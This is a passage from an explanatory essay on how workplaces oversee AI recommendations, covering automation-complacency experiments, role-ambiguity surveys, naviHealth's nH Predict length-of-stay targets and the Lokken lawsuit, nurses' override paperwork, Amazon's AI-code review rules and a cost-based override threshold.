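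Requesting a further review was the right choice for most managers under the study's reward rules, which complicates Wiles and her co-authors' description of the extra requests as managers passing the work along. When asking had no consequences, 98 per cent of the comparison group wanted a review, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost the same number if they had caught more than half. Most had caught fewer than half. In firms with listed agents, managers who read about an AI employee made the choice that fitted their own performance more often than those who read about a tool, by about 17 percentage points.

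The first reviewers did a worse review and then asked someone else to look, which is better than confidently signing a bad document. But the second review takes more staff time, and errors remain if the second reviewer also assumes that the work belongs to someone else.

### Blaming Kevin

If managers are shifting responsibility to the AI system, this creates a practical problem, because a company cannot impose consequences on the system. One manager told the researchers that the office had an agent named Kevin, and that when something went wrong people asked, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* relays Wiles's comment that people who find an error in a spreadsheet usually think they made it, but that if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually decide that Steve had made the error.

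Wiles and colleagues call the resulting gap between who or what people feel is responsible and who can actually face consequences an "accountability wedge". They give the example of an imaginary AI employee in a finance department that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay. A human manager has to approve every payment, but if the manager comes to see the invoice as the AI's work, the AI's recommendation may in practice determine what the company pays.

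This kind of role ambiguity concerns who is responsible for mistakes. The managers in the experiment knew they had to review the documents, but responsibility for a missed error varied. A manager who thinks of the AI as a tool has no one else to blame, whereas a manager with a named AI subordinate can blame the AI without being contradicted.

### Whether having to answer makes people check

If people check less when a mistake seems to be someone else's responsibility, holding them accountable for it should make them check more. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment that later work on this idea usually refers back to. They found that accountability reduced automation bias, the same result that RAND reports.

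Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, studied this question for generative AI in service jobs, with six experiments and 1,370 participants. They examined "AI complacency", a tendency to knowingly skip checking AI output even when it contains errors. They expected complacency to grow when people lack "AI monitoring accountability", the feeling that they will have to justify how they checked.

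In the opening experiment, participants played employees of a marketing agency who had to approve four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. They could see the shop's real details. Two posts were accurate, one wrongly listed the shop as open around the clock, and one offered free shipping on every order when the real offer applied only above $50. Some participants read that they were responsible for checking everything thoroughly, that a manager would review the posts and that they would have to justify their decisions. The others read that they only needed to do a basic check and that the posts could go straight to the client.

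Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent participants were more likely to accept the two false posts. Each additional point on the complacency scale multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.75 for the post about opening hours and 1.6 for the one about the shipping offer. Complacency made no significant difference to whether participants accepted the accurate posts, so it seems to have affected whether they noticed errors, not their general willingness to accept posts.

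A second experiment repeated the test with 160 retail workers. The AI summarised customer reviews and invented praise for the colour options. The pattern was the same, and neither years of experience nor readiness to use AI made a significant difference to complacency.

These results are weaker evidence for accountability as a remedy than the number of experiments suggests. Le and Kunz assigned the instructions at random, but their main analyses used participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt. A conscientious person may feel accountable and check carefully whatever the instructions, which would produce the same pattern. In the first experiment, average felt accountability also differed little between the two sets of instructions (6.07 and 5.63). Once the analysis took complacency into account, felt accountability was not significantly linked to accepting the false posts. The evidence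 that accountability affects wrong acceptance therefore depends on a questionnaire measure of complacency as the intermediate step.

The later experiments better show when accountability might matter. In one, participants processed a customer's refund request after the AI had failed to mention that a charger was missing. Participants who felt less accountable were clearly more complacent only when the procedure was complicated and they also had several other urgent tasks. In the other combinations of procedure and workload, the link was weak and not statistically significant. Accountability seemed to matter most for the people with the least time to check.

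In another experiment, an AI scheduled a clinic's appointments but ignored a doctor's request for a short break. Complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output when their work depended on colleagues, but not when they worked alone. Le and Kunz suggest that people in a team assume someone else will notice. This fits what happened in the firms that list AI agents, where managers given ALEX-3's documents sent more of them to another reviewer.

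In the final experiment, an AI-written letter rejected a warranty claim by blaming the customer's home power supply, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the television. Some participants read that the company would judge them on whether they followed its review procedure, and others that it would judge them on the result, including whether the customer was satisfied. Among participants judged on procedure, the more complacent were more inclined to trust an incorrect output. This link disappeared among those judged on results.

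When a company makes staff tick a box to confirm that they have read the AI's draft, it holds them accountable for following a procedure, and they can tick the box without noticing what is wrong with the draft. Judging staff by results gives them a reason to care whether the letter is true, but it is less fair when the result depends on things they could not see. Participants in all these experiments had the correct information in front of them and could reject the output, unlike the German loan consultants.

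### Habits that form before the error

Accountability may also come too late, after workers have become used to accepting what the system gives them. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises experiments in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When a direct-answer system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

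Spatola's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its strength. If the finding holds, managers who judge a system by its first few months may miss the harm. Direct answers save time immediately, but the harm appears only when the system is wrong, and by then the team may have lost the habit of checking its answers. If a manager then announces that everyone is accountable for errors, workers will need a skill that the system's design has allowed to weaken.

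Incentives also affect whether explanations help. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce excessive reliance only when reading them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. Accountability can give workers that reason, but it doesn't give them more time or make the explanation easier to read.

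### Workers who are unsure of their part

Unclear responsibility can also affect workers, even when no error gets through. Three surveys of people in China, published in August 2026, covered this directly.

Zhang, Zhang and Dong (2026), in *Dual pathways of generative AI use*, surveyed 541 employees of five high-technology firms in Tianjin. Six items, including "I do not know exactly what is expected of me", measured role ambiguity on a five-point scale. An employee whose generative AI use was one standard deviation above another's tended to score about a third of a standard deviation higher on role ambiguity (standardised coefficient 0.35). Employees who reported more ambiguity tended to collaborate less with AI (−0.23).

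But heavier users also reported more confidence in taking on broader tasks at work, and this link was exactly as strong as the link between heavier use and ambiguity. The same person may feel able to do more while being less sure which tasks are theirs. For example, an analyst who can now draft a contract with an AI system may be unsure whether drafting contracts is part of the job.

The link between AI use and ambiguity was much weaker for employees with high AI literacy, meaning the ability to use, understand and evaluate AI systems. The coefficient was 0.56 for employees one standard deviation below average in literacy and 0.14 for those one standard deviation above. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training. However, employees with higher literacy in their study reported slightly more ambiguity overall (r = 0.24), which complicates that recommendation. These employees may also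 be more aware of what their employer has left undecided.

Zhang and colleagues asked all their questions at one time, so the survey cannot show whether AI use or role ambiguity came first. Using AI may make a job less clear, but it is just as plausible that employees whose managers explain little turn to AI to work out what to do, or that a company in the middle of a reorganisation gives people new software and vague duties at once. As in the older studies of role ambiguity, people's mood or habit of agreeing with statements may also have linked the scales, which might help explain why employees who felt more ambiguity also felt more confident. The percentages for the three youngest age groups are identical to those for the three shortest lengths of service, which looks like a reporting error.

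In a survey by Wiles and colleagues, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee worried more about their job security and had less trust in how their organisation would use AI. When the researchers assigned the description at random in an experiment, it had no significant effect on managers' worries about their jobs. The link in the survey may therefore reflect other differences between companies. But the experiment doesn't rule out an effect, because a single paragraph about ALEX-3 is a much weaker influence than months of messages from one's own employer. Rogelberg nevertheless reports the higher job worries and lower trust as results of the experiment.

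### Following people over time

A better design follows the same people over time and accounts for where they started. Tao, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Human–AI collaboration role ambiguity and university teachers’ professional identity*, surveyed full-time university teachers in mainland China three times, at four-week intervals. Of the 1,300 teachers who began, 1,074 gave complete answers. The survey used the six ambiguity items from Rizzo, House and Lirtzman's 1970 questionnaire and asked teachers to answer about their AI-supported work, including teaching, research and supervision. It also measured how meaningful the teachers found their work and how strongly they identified with their profession.

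Teachers who reported more ambiguity at the start found their work less meaningful four weeks later, with a simple correlation of −0.47. Much of this link reflected how meaningful they already found their work at the start. After Tao and colleagues adjusted for that and for differences such as age, rank and discipline, the coefficient fell to −0.19, and ambiguity explained a further three per cent or so of the variation between teachers. For professional identity after eight weeks, the adjusted coefficient was −0.15, and ambiguity explained nearly two per cent more of the variation. Tao and colleagues call both effects small.

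How often teachers used AI made no significant difference to either outcome once the analysis included the other factors. A teacher who uses AI every day but knows who checks the marks and whose name goes on the feedback may therefore be better off than an occasional user who knows neither. The survey cannot prove this, because teachers volunteered and nobody assigned them clear or unclear roles. Tao and colleagues also tested the relationship in only one direction. They could have used their repeated measurements to test whether teachers who are losing their attachment to the profession come to see their duties as less clear.

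The third survey measured clarity rather than ambiguity. Jiang, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Employee–AI Collaboration and Career Sustainability*, recruited employees through a Chinese online panel and kept only those whose employers required them to use AI. Of the 470 people who gave valid answers in the first round, 398 completed all three rounds, which were about three weeks apart. Ten items measured whether employees understood what AI was for in their work, for instance whether they knew why their organisation would use it for particular tasks.

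Jiang and colleagues found that employees who worked more closely with AI did more job crafting, meaning they changed their tasks, working relationships or ways of working to suit themselves better. This link was somewhat stronger for employees with a clearer view of AI's role, with a coefficient of 0.10 for the difference, which they describe as modest. Employees who did more job crafting also tended to view their long-term career prospects more favourably.

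Jiang and colleagues spread their questions over six weeks but measured each variable only once, so they could not adjust for how much job crafting people were doing at the start. Tao and colleagues did make this kind of adjustment for meaningful work. In Jiang and colleagues' study, employees who already liked to reshape their jobs may have sought out AI and asked what it was for. The survey also did not record which AI systems people used or which industry they worked in, so it cannot show whether clarity matters more for a system that rejects loans than for one that drafts emails.

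Taken at face value, the surveys suggest that clear roles help workers a little. None of them tested a change in the rules, however, so they do not show that a company can produce the benefit by writing clearer ones. Jiang and colleagues recommend that employers adopt a written charter setting out what AI does, what people decide and who answers for the result, but they do not expect it to achieve much unless workers also have autonomy and manageable workloads.

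## Being told both to follow the AI and to use judgment

An employer may promise in a written charter that people make the final decision, yet reward workers in appraisals for agreeing with the software. Workers learn what their employer wants from the staff manual, but also from targets, forms, caseloads and the questions a supervisor asks after a missed target. If the employer tells them in the manual to use their judgment but pushes them in these other ways to follow the AI, they face intra-sender conflict, the Michigan scheme's term for incompatible demands from the same source.

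Outsiders can easily miss this conflict because each instruction looks reasonable on its own. An employer can truthfully tell a customer or a court that no rule obliges staff to follow the AI, even if following it was the safest way for workers to keep their jobs. Employers can create the conflict by setting targets for agreement with the AI, asking for extra paperwork when workers depart from it, assigning more cases than anyone could check, or requiring staff to use AI and then sign for the result.

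### A target for matching the estimate

The fullest account of an agreement target concerns naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its clients are Medicare Advantage plans, which are taxpayer-funded private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and placed it in its Optum division. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, investigated the company using internal documents and interviews with former employees. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Finalist*, which honours their work, reprints the articles.

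naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. For an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, the estimate was 16.6 days. A case manager enters the details, follows the patient's progress and either asks for more time or recommends that the insurer stop paying. One of the company's physicians, called a medical reviewer, makes the final decision.

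According to the internal documents, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days nH Predict estimated. It narrowed the margin to less than 1 per cent for 2023. Former employees told STAT that anyone who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

The company applied the target to a case manager's patients as a group. If the estimates for ten patients added up to 100 days, the ten could stay 101 days in total. A case manager could therefore keep one patient five extra days if the others left a total of four days early. The 2023 figure also counted patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to go home, which gave case managers a little more leeway. The target therefore allowed any particular extension, but case managers had to make up for it with shorter stays elsewhere.

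Even a case manager with perfect judgment could miss such a target by bad luck. As an invented example, suppose a case manager handles 400 patients a year, and the estimates are right on average, at 17 days, but individual stays vary with a standard deviation of eight days. By chance alone, total days would exceed the estimates by more than 3 per cent in about one year in ten, and by more than 1 per cent in about one year in three. Real patients do recover at very different speeds, and a 1 per cent margin leaves little room for that variation.

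A company-wide average would vary much less, because it covers far more patients. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1 per cent target used company-wide data, that it was one of several measures and that supervisors would look into the reasons for a miss. However, one document STAT obtained listed the target among an individual case manager's goals for the year.

According to the former employees, supervisors pressed case managers to follow the estimates. If someone repeatedly tried to extend stays, supervisors asked whether that person needed retraining. If a patient appealed a denial, supervisors asked what had gone wrong. One training document told case managers that if a nurse thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave, they should point out that the estimate came from a comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

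Sometimes the case managers had good reason to depart from the estimate. In 2021 they complained to each other that medical reviewers had overruled them on patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics when the estimated stay ran out. Medicare counts that treatment as skilled care, which it normally covers. The case managers had recorded the patients' need for it but could not change the result.

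Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, said that naviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she attributed to her caseload, so it is unclear whether missing the length-of-stay goal alone would have led to her dismissal. She used to tell angry families that she was only a messenger because a physician made the decision.

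UnitedHealth rejects this account. It told STAT that staff use nH Predict as a guide for informing families and care providers, and that medical directors decide on denials by applying Medicare's criteria. It also said the claim that it encourages employees to use a tool to deny care is false. In 2026 an Optum spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that physicians, not AI, determine what is medically necessary (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

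The two accounts are partly compatible. A physician could sign every denial while case managers, because of the target, held back some requests that a physician might have granted. Lynch and two other former case managers said that naviHealth refused most requests for longer stays, if staff dared to make them at all. The company's records of physicians' decisions would not include extensions that nobody requested.

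The documents are good evidence that the targets existed. The evidence that the company punished workers for missing them is weaker, because it comes from a handful of mostly anonymous former employees, and it cannot show how often this happened.

### The Lokken lawsuit

On 14 November 2023, the day STAT published its report on the 1 per cent target, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

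The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth uses nH Predict in place of medical professionals, and that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the estimates. The complaint cites the STAT article as its source for the 1 per cent target and the discipline, so it does not independently confirm that reporting.

Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let two contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. To decide whether the company kept that promise, a court may have to look beyond the physician's signature and examine how much of the decision the physician and the case manager made themselves.

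In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which documents UnitedHealth had to give the plaintiffs before trial. The table shows the main parts of her *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth had to provide | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Documents since January 2017 on how it trained staff to assess nursing-home claims, and the names of everyone who trained medical directors and care coordinators to use nH Predict | Documents about types of hospital where, on the company's evidence, staff do not use the tool |
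| Evaluation, pay and discipline | Documents since November 2017 on care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay | The disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| The tool | Documents on how it works, what the company hoped to gain and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
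| Oversight | Documents from the company's AI Review Board about nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of other AI tools |
| Denials | Names and contact details of staff who helped decide on denials for 300 members of the proposed class | The same details for the rest of the class |

National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) lists the request about employee incentives, which covered evaluation, pay and discipline, as denied, but Elkins granted it in part. She refused only the broad version, which would have exposed the disciplinary records of everyone at naviHealth.

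UnitedHealth had objected to handing over anything from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. Elkins disagreed, because a change in incentives, discipline or evaluations after that date could be circumstantial evidence for the plaintiffs. Comparing the two periods is a sensible way to test the claim about pressure. The tool may have changed little if case managers already had to justify long stays in 2018, but the former employees' account becomes more convincing if supervisors began questioning those stays only when the tool was introduced.

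Elkins also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but also the company's if many earlier stays had been wasteful.

She did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage, leaving that dispute for later in the case. *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The parties were to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The court has since issued further scheduling orders, so these dates may have moved. Georgetown Law's list of filings,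 which runs to 18 September 2026, shows a new answer from UnitedHealth but no judgment on the contract claims.

In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers say that one way to measure the loss is the extra premium that members paid. On this theory, members paid for qualified people to review their claims and received a cheaper substitute, so even a member whose claim the company decided correctly could have paid too much.

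### Where the 90 per cent comes from

The plaintiffs' widely repeated allegation of a 90 per cent error rate rests on their belief, explained later in the same complaint, that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed when patients appeal. That rate covers only the denials that somebody challenged, so it does not directly measure how many denials were wrong, and it is an even less direct measure of how often the tool was wrong.

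*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12 per cent of requests, and patients or their care providers appealed against 18 per cent of those denials. The insurers overturned 95 per cent of the appealed denials, and 97 per cent of those that naviHealth had issued.

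Out of every 100 denials by these insurers, then, about 18 led to an appeal, and 17 of those appeals ended in the patient's favour. Nobody tested the other 82, so if every reversal corrected a mistake, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17 to 99 per cent. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would mean the untested denials were more often correct than the tested ones. But some patients with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal, and the inspector general was worried about the denials that went unchallenged.

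The inspector general's figures are about nursing home admissions, whereas naviHealth's targets were about how long patients stayed. To measure the error in a length-of-stay estimate, researchers would have to compare the estimated days with the days patients needed. STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had published no study of how nH Predict performs in practice.

The plaintiffs' claim that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal has a similar weakness, because it comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, a different kind of insurance. The inspector general's figure of 18 per cent is a far better guide to nursing-home admissions. It still means that more than four in five patients did not appeal a decision that the insurer would probably have looked at again, so a case manager could not usually rely on appeals to correct a bad denial.

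### Paperwork for disagreeing

An employer can leave the decision to its staff but make one choice slower than the other. A nurse may need a single click to accept an alert but a written reason to reject it. If she gets 30 alerts in a shift and thinks ten are wrong, spending three minutes explaining each rejection will take half an hour away from her patients. She can save that time only by accepting alerts she thinks are wrong, even though no one has told her to.

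Black Book Research, a market-research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026 about AI in their hospitals. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 57 per cent said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58 per cent spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. Only 38 per cent felt safe overriding the AI.

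About half of the nurses also said that managers use data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching, and 56 per cent said managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context. A nurse who delays one patient's medication to help a colleague with an emergency may have made the right choice, but the delay could appear on a dashboard as a late dose, and she would have to explain it herself.

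Just over half had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags, and 49 per cent used workarounds to reduce alerts. A third were less willing to report a near miss, an error that almost harmed a patient. Hospitals rely on such reports to find dangerous routines, so monitoring meant to improve safety may be hiding some risks.

The survey shows that many of the 202 nurses expect to have to defend a departure from a recommendation, but not that paperwork led anyone to accept a recommendation they thought was wrong. Even if the nurses were a random sample, the figure of 38 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, and a commercial poll may attract nurses with a grievance. "Safe" could mean safe from criticism or safe for the patient, and some of the other 62 per cent may have been unsure.

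Hospitals have good reasons to ask nurses to explain why they overrode the software. The next shift needs to know why a patient did not get the recommended treatment, and the hospital can use the explanations to find where its software fails. But nurses who accept a wrong recommendation usually don't have to write anything. The record therefore consists mainly of reasons from those who disagreed, and a manager who reads it will mostly see overrides that need explaining.

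Some workers cannot even find the person they should explain themselves to. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, opens with a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for someone with the power to override the scheduling software, fails, and turns up for a shift she had asked not to work. The story doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why workers with a right to object also need someone who can act on their objections.

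### Clerks who rarely changed the result

The rules in Poland's job centres let clerks override a computer system's decisions, but clerks rarely did. From 2014 the system sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a set of questions, and the profile determined what kinds of help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, found that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred. It attributed this to a lack of time, fear of how superiors would react and a belief that the computer was objective. The government has since abandoned the system.

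A low rate of changes does not prove that clerks accepted profiles they thought were wrong. They might have found the profile acceptable in 99 cases out of 100, although that would be remarkable for a short questionnaire about people's chances of finding work. Clerks could also have influenced the result by how they typed in the answers, and the statistics would not have counted that as a change. To tell whether clerks agreed or gave in, researchers would need to know how many profiles the clerks privately thought were wrong.

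The explanations resemble those in the other cases, though no one in Poland had to meet a target of 1 per cent. A clerk with people waiting and a superior who might ask questions has enough reason to leave the profile unchanged.

### No time to check

A naviHealth case manager whom STAT observed had 27 patients, and had had 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour week, 27 patients leaves about an hour and a half for each, and 40 leaves one hour, to gather documents, attend meetings and speak to the patient or the family. The case manager said it was impossible to do all of this correctly and that patients lost out.

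The physicians who made the final decisions may have been just as short of time. When employees complained in 2021 that one reviewer kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company did not know of such complaints and trains its reviewers to read every document in a case.

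If the supervisor was right, the two human checks were weaker than they looked. The case manager could hope the physician would read the notes and notice the antibiotics, while the physician could assume the case manager had already dealt with anything unusual. Similarly, Le and Kunz found in experiments that complacent people were less willing to oversee AI output if their work depended on colleagues.

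In a more extreme allegation, plaintiffs suing the insurer Cigna say that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they asked a federal court in California on 30 October to certify a class of three million. No one can read a medical file in a second. A doctor might reasonably apply one decision to a large group of identical claims, but that would be a judgment about a rule, not a review of each patient's case.

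This kind of contradiction can arise without anyone intending it. A compliance department may require staff to review every recommendation, while an operations department sets the caseload on the assumption that AI makes the work faster. Because the demands come from different members of the worker's role set, this is inter-sender conflict, the kind of intra-role conflict that the factory foreman faces. Each demand is reasonable by its own department's standards, and only the worker with 40 files to review can see that they are incompatible.

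AI may also use up the time it was supposed to save. In the Black Book survey, 63 per cent of nurses said AI tools had added tasks without removing old ones, and 55 per cent said they spent more time validating or correcting outputs. If a hospital cuts staff because it expects savings that do not arrive, the remaining nurses will have more outputs to check and less time to check them.

### Using AI and signing for it

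Software engineers can face a different pair of demands. Their employer wants them to use AI as much as possible, but a named person must approve the output. Amazon became the best-known example in March 2026, after its shopping site failed and more than 22,000 users reported problems. What Amazon required is still disputed.

The Financial Times reported on an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, described new safeguards for Amazon's retail engineers. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), these included a rule that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune that no such requirement existed. Several outlets nevertheless reported the rule as fact, but they relied on the same Financial Times report and so don't independently confirm it. One of them, The Decoder, noted that Amazon had always had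 ordinary code reviews and that only the special approval for AI-assisted work would be new.

Amazon has confirmed a narrower rule in its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. After an AI tool was linked to an outage there, the company said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, The Stack reported. Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, and it maintained that the outage affected a single service.

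The reports agree more that Amazon was pushing its engineers to use AI, but they differ on the details. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* describes dashboards that track whether engineers reach a minimum level of AI use each day. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, mentions a target for 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Meta and Uber also measure AI use, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry. Their performance reviews track how many tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes, engineers use.

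A target for using AI is less restrictive than naviHealth's target for matching its output, because an engineer can reject an AI system's solution and still count as a user. But doing a task by hand because it seems too delicate for AI makes the target harder to meet, and rejecting suggestions takes time, which may lower the engineer's measured productivity. If the signature then makes the engineer answerable for the change, the engineer bears the consequences of a way of working that the company chose.

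A senior engineer who has to approve colleagues' work has a simpler problem, which is lack of time. If five junior engineers each submit four AI-assisted changes a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes, the reviews alone would take six hours and 40 minutes. AI helps juniors produce changes faster, so the number to review may grow. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* noted that the reported rule would add work for a workforce from which Amazon had cut more than 30,000 people since October 2025. A reviewer under that pressure may sign changes after a glance, and the signature will look the same as one given after a careful reading.

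Amazon's explanation of the one outage it connects with AI shows how responsibility can fall on the user. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as blaming an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This was a case of wrong acceptance, yet Amazon publicly described the cause as a user error unrelated to AI, while conceding that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have.

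"User error" is accurate if it means that a person took the last step, but it leaves out the agent that gave the advice, whoever failed to update the wiki, and the managers who wanted engineers to use such agents. Whether the engineer should have noticed the problem depends on facts that Amazon has not published, such as how the agent presented its source and how much time the engineer had to check. Amazon's concession about its systems may be the more useful part of the explanation, because engineers will sometimes accept bad advice and a company can limit the damage from one person's mistake.

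### What employers gain from fewer departures

Employers often have better reasons than saving money for limiting overrides. If each worker follows their own judgment, similar people may get different decisions depending on who handles the case. The German bank brought in its lending tool partly to prevent this. A worker's confidence also doesn't prove that an override will improve the decision. That depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

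UnitedHealth can also point out that for decades some nursing homes earned more by keeping patients as long as possible, and at times billed Medicare for care patients did not need. STAT reported this alongside its criticism of the insurer. Patrick Conway, who ran the Optum unit that included naviHealth, argued that people would generally rather be at home. One former case manager supported the tool for that reason and because leaving a nursing home lowers the risk of infection. An insurer that accepted every nursing home's view would be relying on facilities that also had a financial interest in the decision.

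These are good arguments for comparing stays with an estimate and asking about large differences, but they do not support the target STAT described. If the aim were consistency, a case manager whose patients left far too early should have worried supervisors as much as one whose patients stayed too long. But the target limited only how long patients stayed, so a case manager whose patients went home 20 per cent sooner than estimated would have met it easily.

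Employers have a stronger case for limiting workers' discretion in jobs where one person's decision affects many others. A worker who ignores a shift schedule or a supply plan can disrupt many colleagues' work, as the supply chain analyst in Lee and colleagues' interviews complained. An engineer's change can stop customers across a country from paying for their shopping, which is a good reason to have a second person review it. An extra week in a nursing home costs the insurer money, but no other patient's recovery depends on it. At naviHealth, one patient's stay affected the others only because the target was based on their combined days.

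## When an override makes the decision better

Suppose a claims handler suspects that her software is wrong to recommend refusing a payout. She can follow the recommendation or pay the claim, and either choice could be a mistake. The better choice depends on how likely the software is to be wrong about this claim and how much harm each mistake would do to the claimant and the insurer, leaving aside any blame the handler might face.

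### The override threshold

Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong, given everything the worker knows about the case. Let A be the loss from wrongly accepting the AI's advice and B the loss from wrongly overriding it. When there are only two options, one is right whenever the other is wrong.

- Following the AI costs A if it is wrong, so the expected cost is p × A.
- Overriding it costs B if it was right, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × B.

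Overriding has the lower expected cost when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

p > B ÷ (A + B)

The fraction on the right is the override threshold. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is one half, and the handler should override only when the software is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong acceptance is twice as bad as a wrong override, the threshold falls to one third. If a wrong override is three times as bad as a wrong acceptance, it rises to three quarters. The handler needs to know only how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

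The rule is a special case of one that Elkan (2001) set out for classification software in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, that the software should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, apply the same calculation to donated kidneys. In the United States, kidneys from deceased donors go to patients in a fixed order of priority, but a kidney deteriorates while each patient's team considers it, and nearly 30 per cent of those recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. Leaving the order early may save a kidney, but it passes over people who were ahead in the queue. Pollack and colleagues counted the risk of losing a kidney as twice as bad as bypassing the queue needlessly, so leaving the order makes sense once there is at least a one in three chance that none of the first 100 offers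 will succeed.

The threshold is applied to what the worker knew at the time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter ideal, in which people follow AI recommendations if and only if they are correct. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which recommendations are correct, so even a worker who chooses well will sometimes fall short of this ideal. Suppose software advises a nurse to send a patient home, and missing a heart attack would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary examination. The threshold for keeping the patient is then a 1/21 chance of a heart attack, or about 5 per cent. If the nurse keeps ten such patients, each with a 10 per cent chance, she will on average be wrong about nine of them, but she will do less than half the harm of sending all ten home. A manager who counted only how many of her overrides proved right would think she had poor judgment.

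### Doubt in a thousand cases

A worker rarely knows p directly. She usually has only a feeling that something is off, and how well that feeling indicates an error depends on how often she has it when the AI is right. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the worker feels doubt in 60 per cent of the cases where it is wrong and 10 per cent of the cases where it is right.

| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
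|---|---|---|---|
| Worker feels doubt | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Worker feels no doubt | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

This worker is perceptive, since she is six times as likely to doubt a wrong recommendation as a right one. But only 60 of her 150 doubts are justified, so p is 0.40 when she feels doubt. The AI is right so often that she doubts more right recommendations than wrong ones, even though she doubts a much smaller share of them.

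If both mistakes are equally harmful, she should not act on doubt alone. Overriding whenever she has doubts would correct 60 errors and create 90, raising the total from 100 to 130. If a wrong acceptance does twice as much harm as a wrong override, accepting everything does 200 units of harm, whereas overriding on every doubt does 170, with 80 from the 40 errors she misses and 90 from her wrong overrides. The threshold for overriding has fallen from 0.50 to 0.33, below her p of 0.40, although her judgment has not changed.

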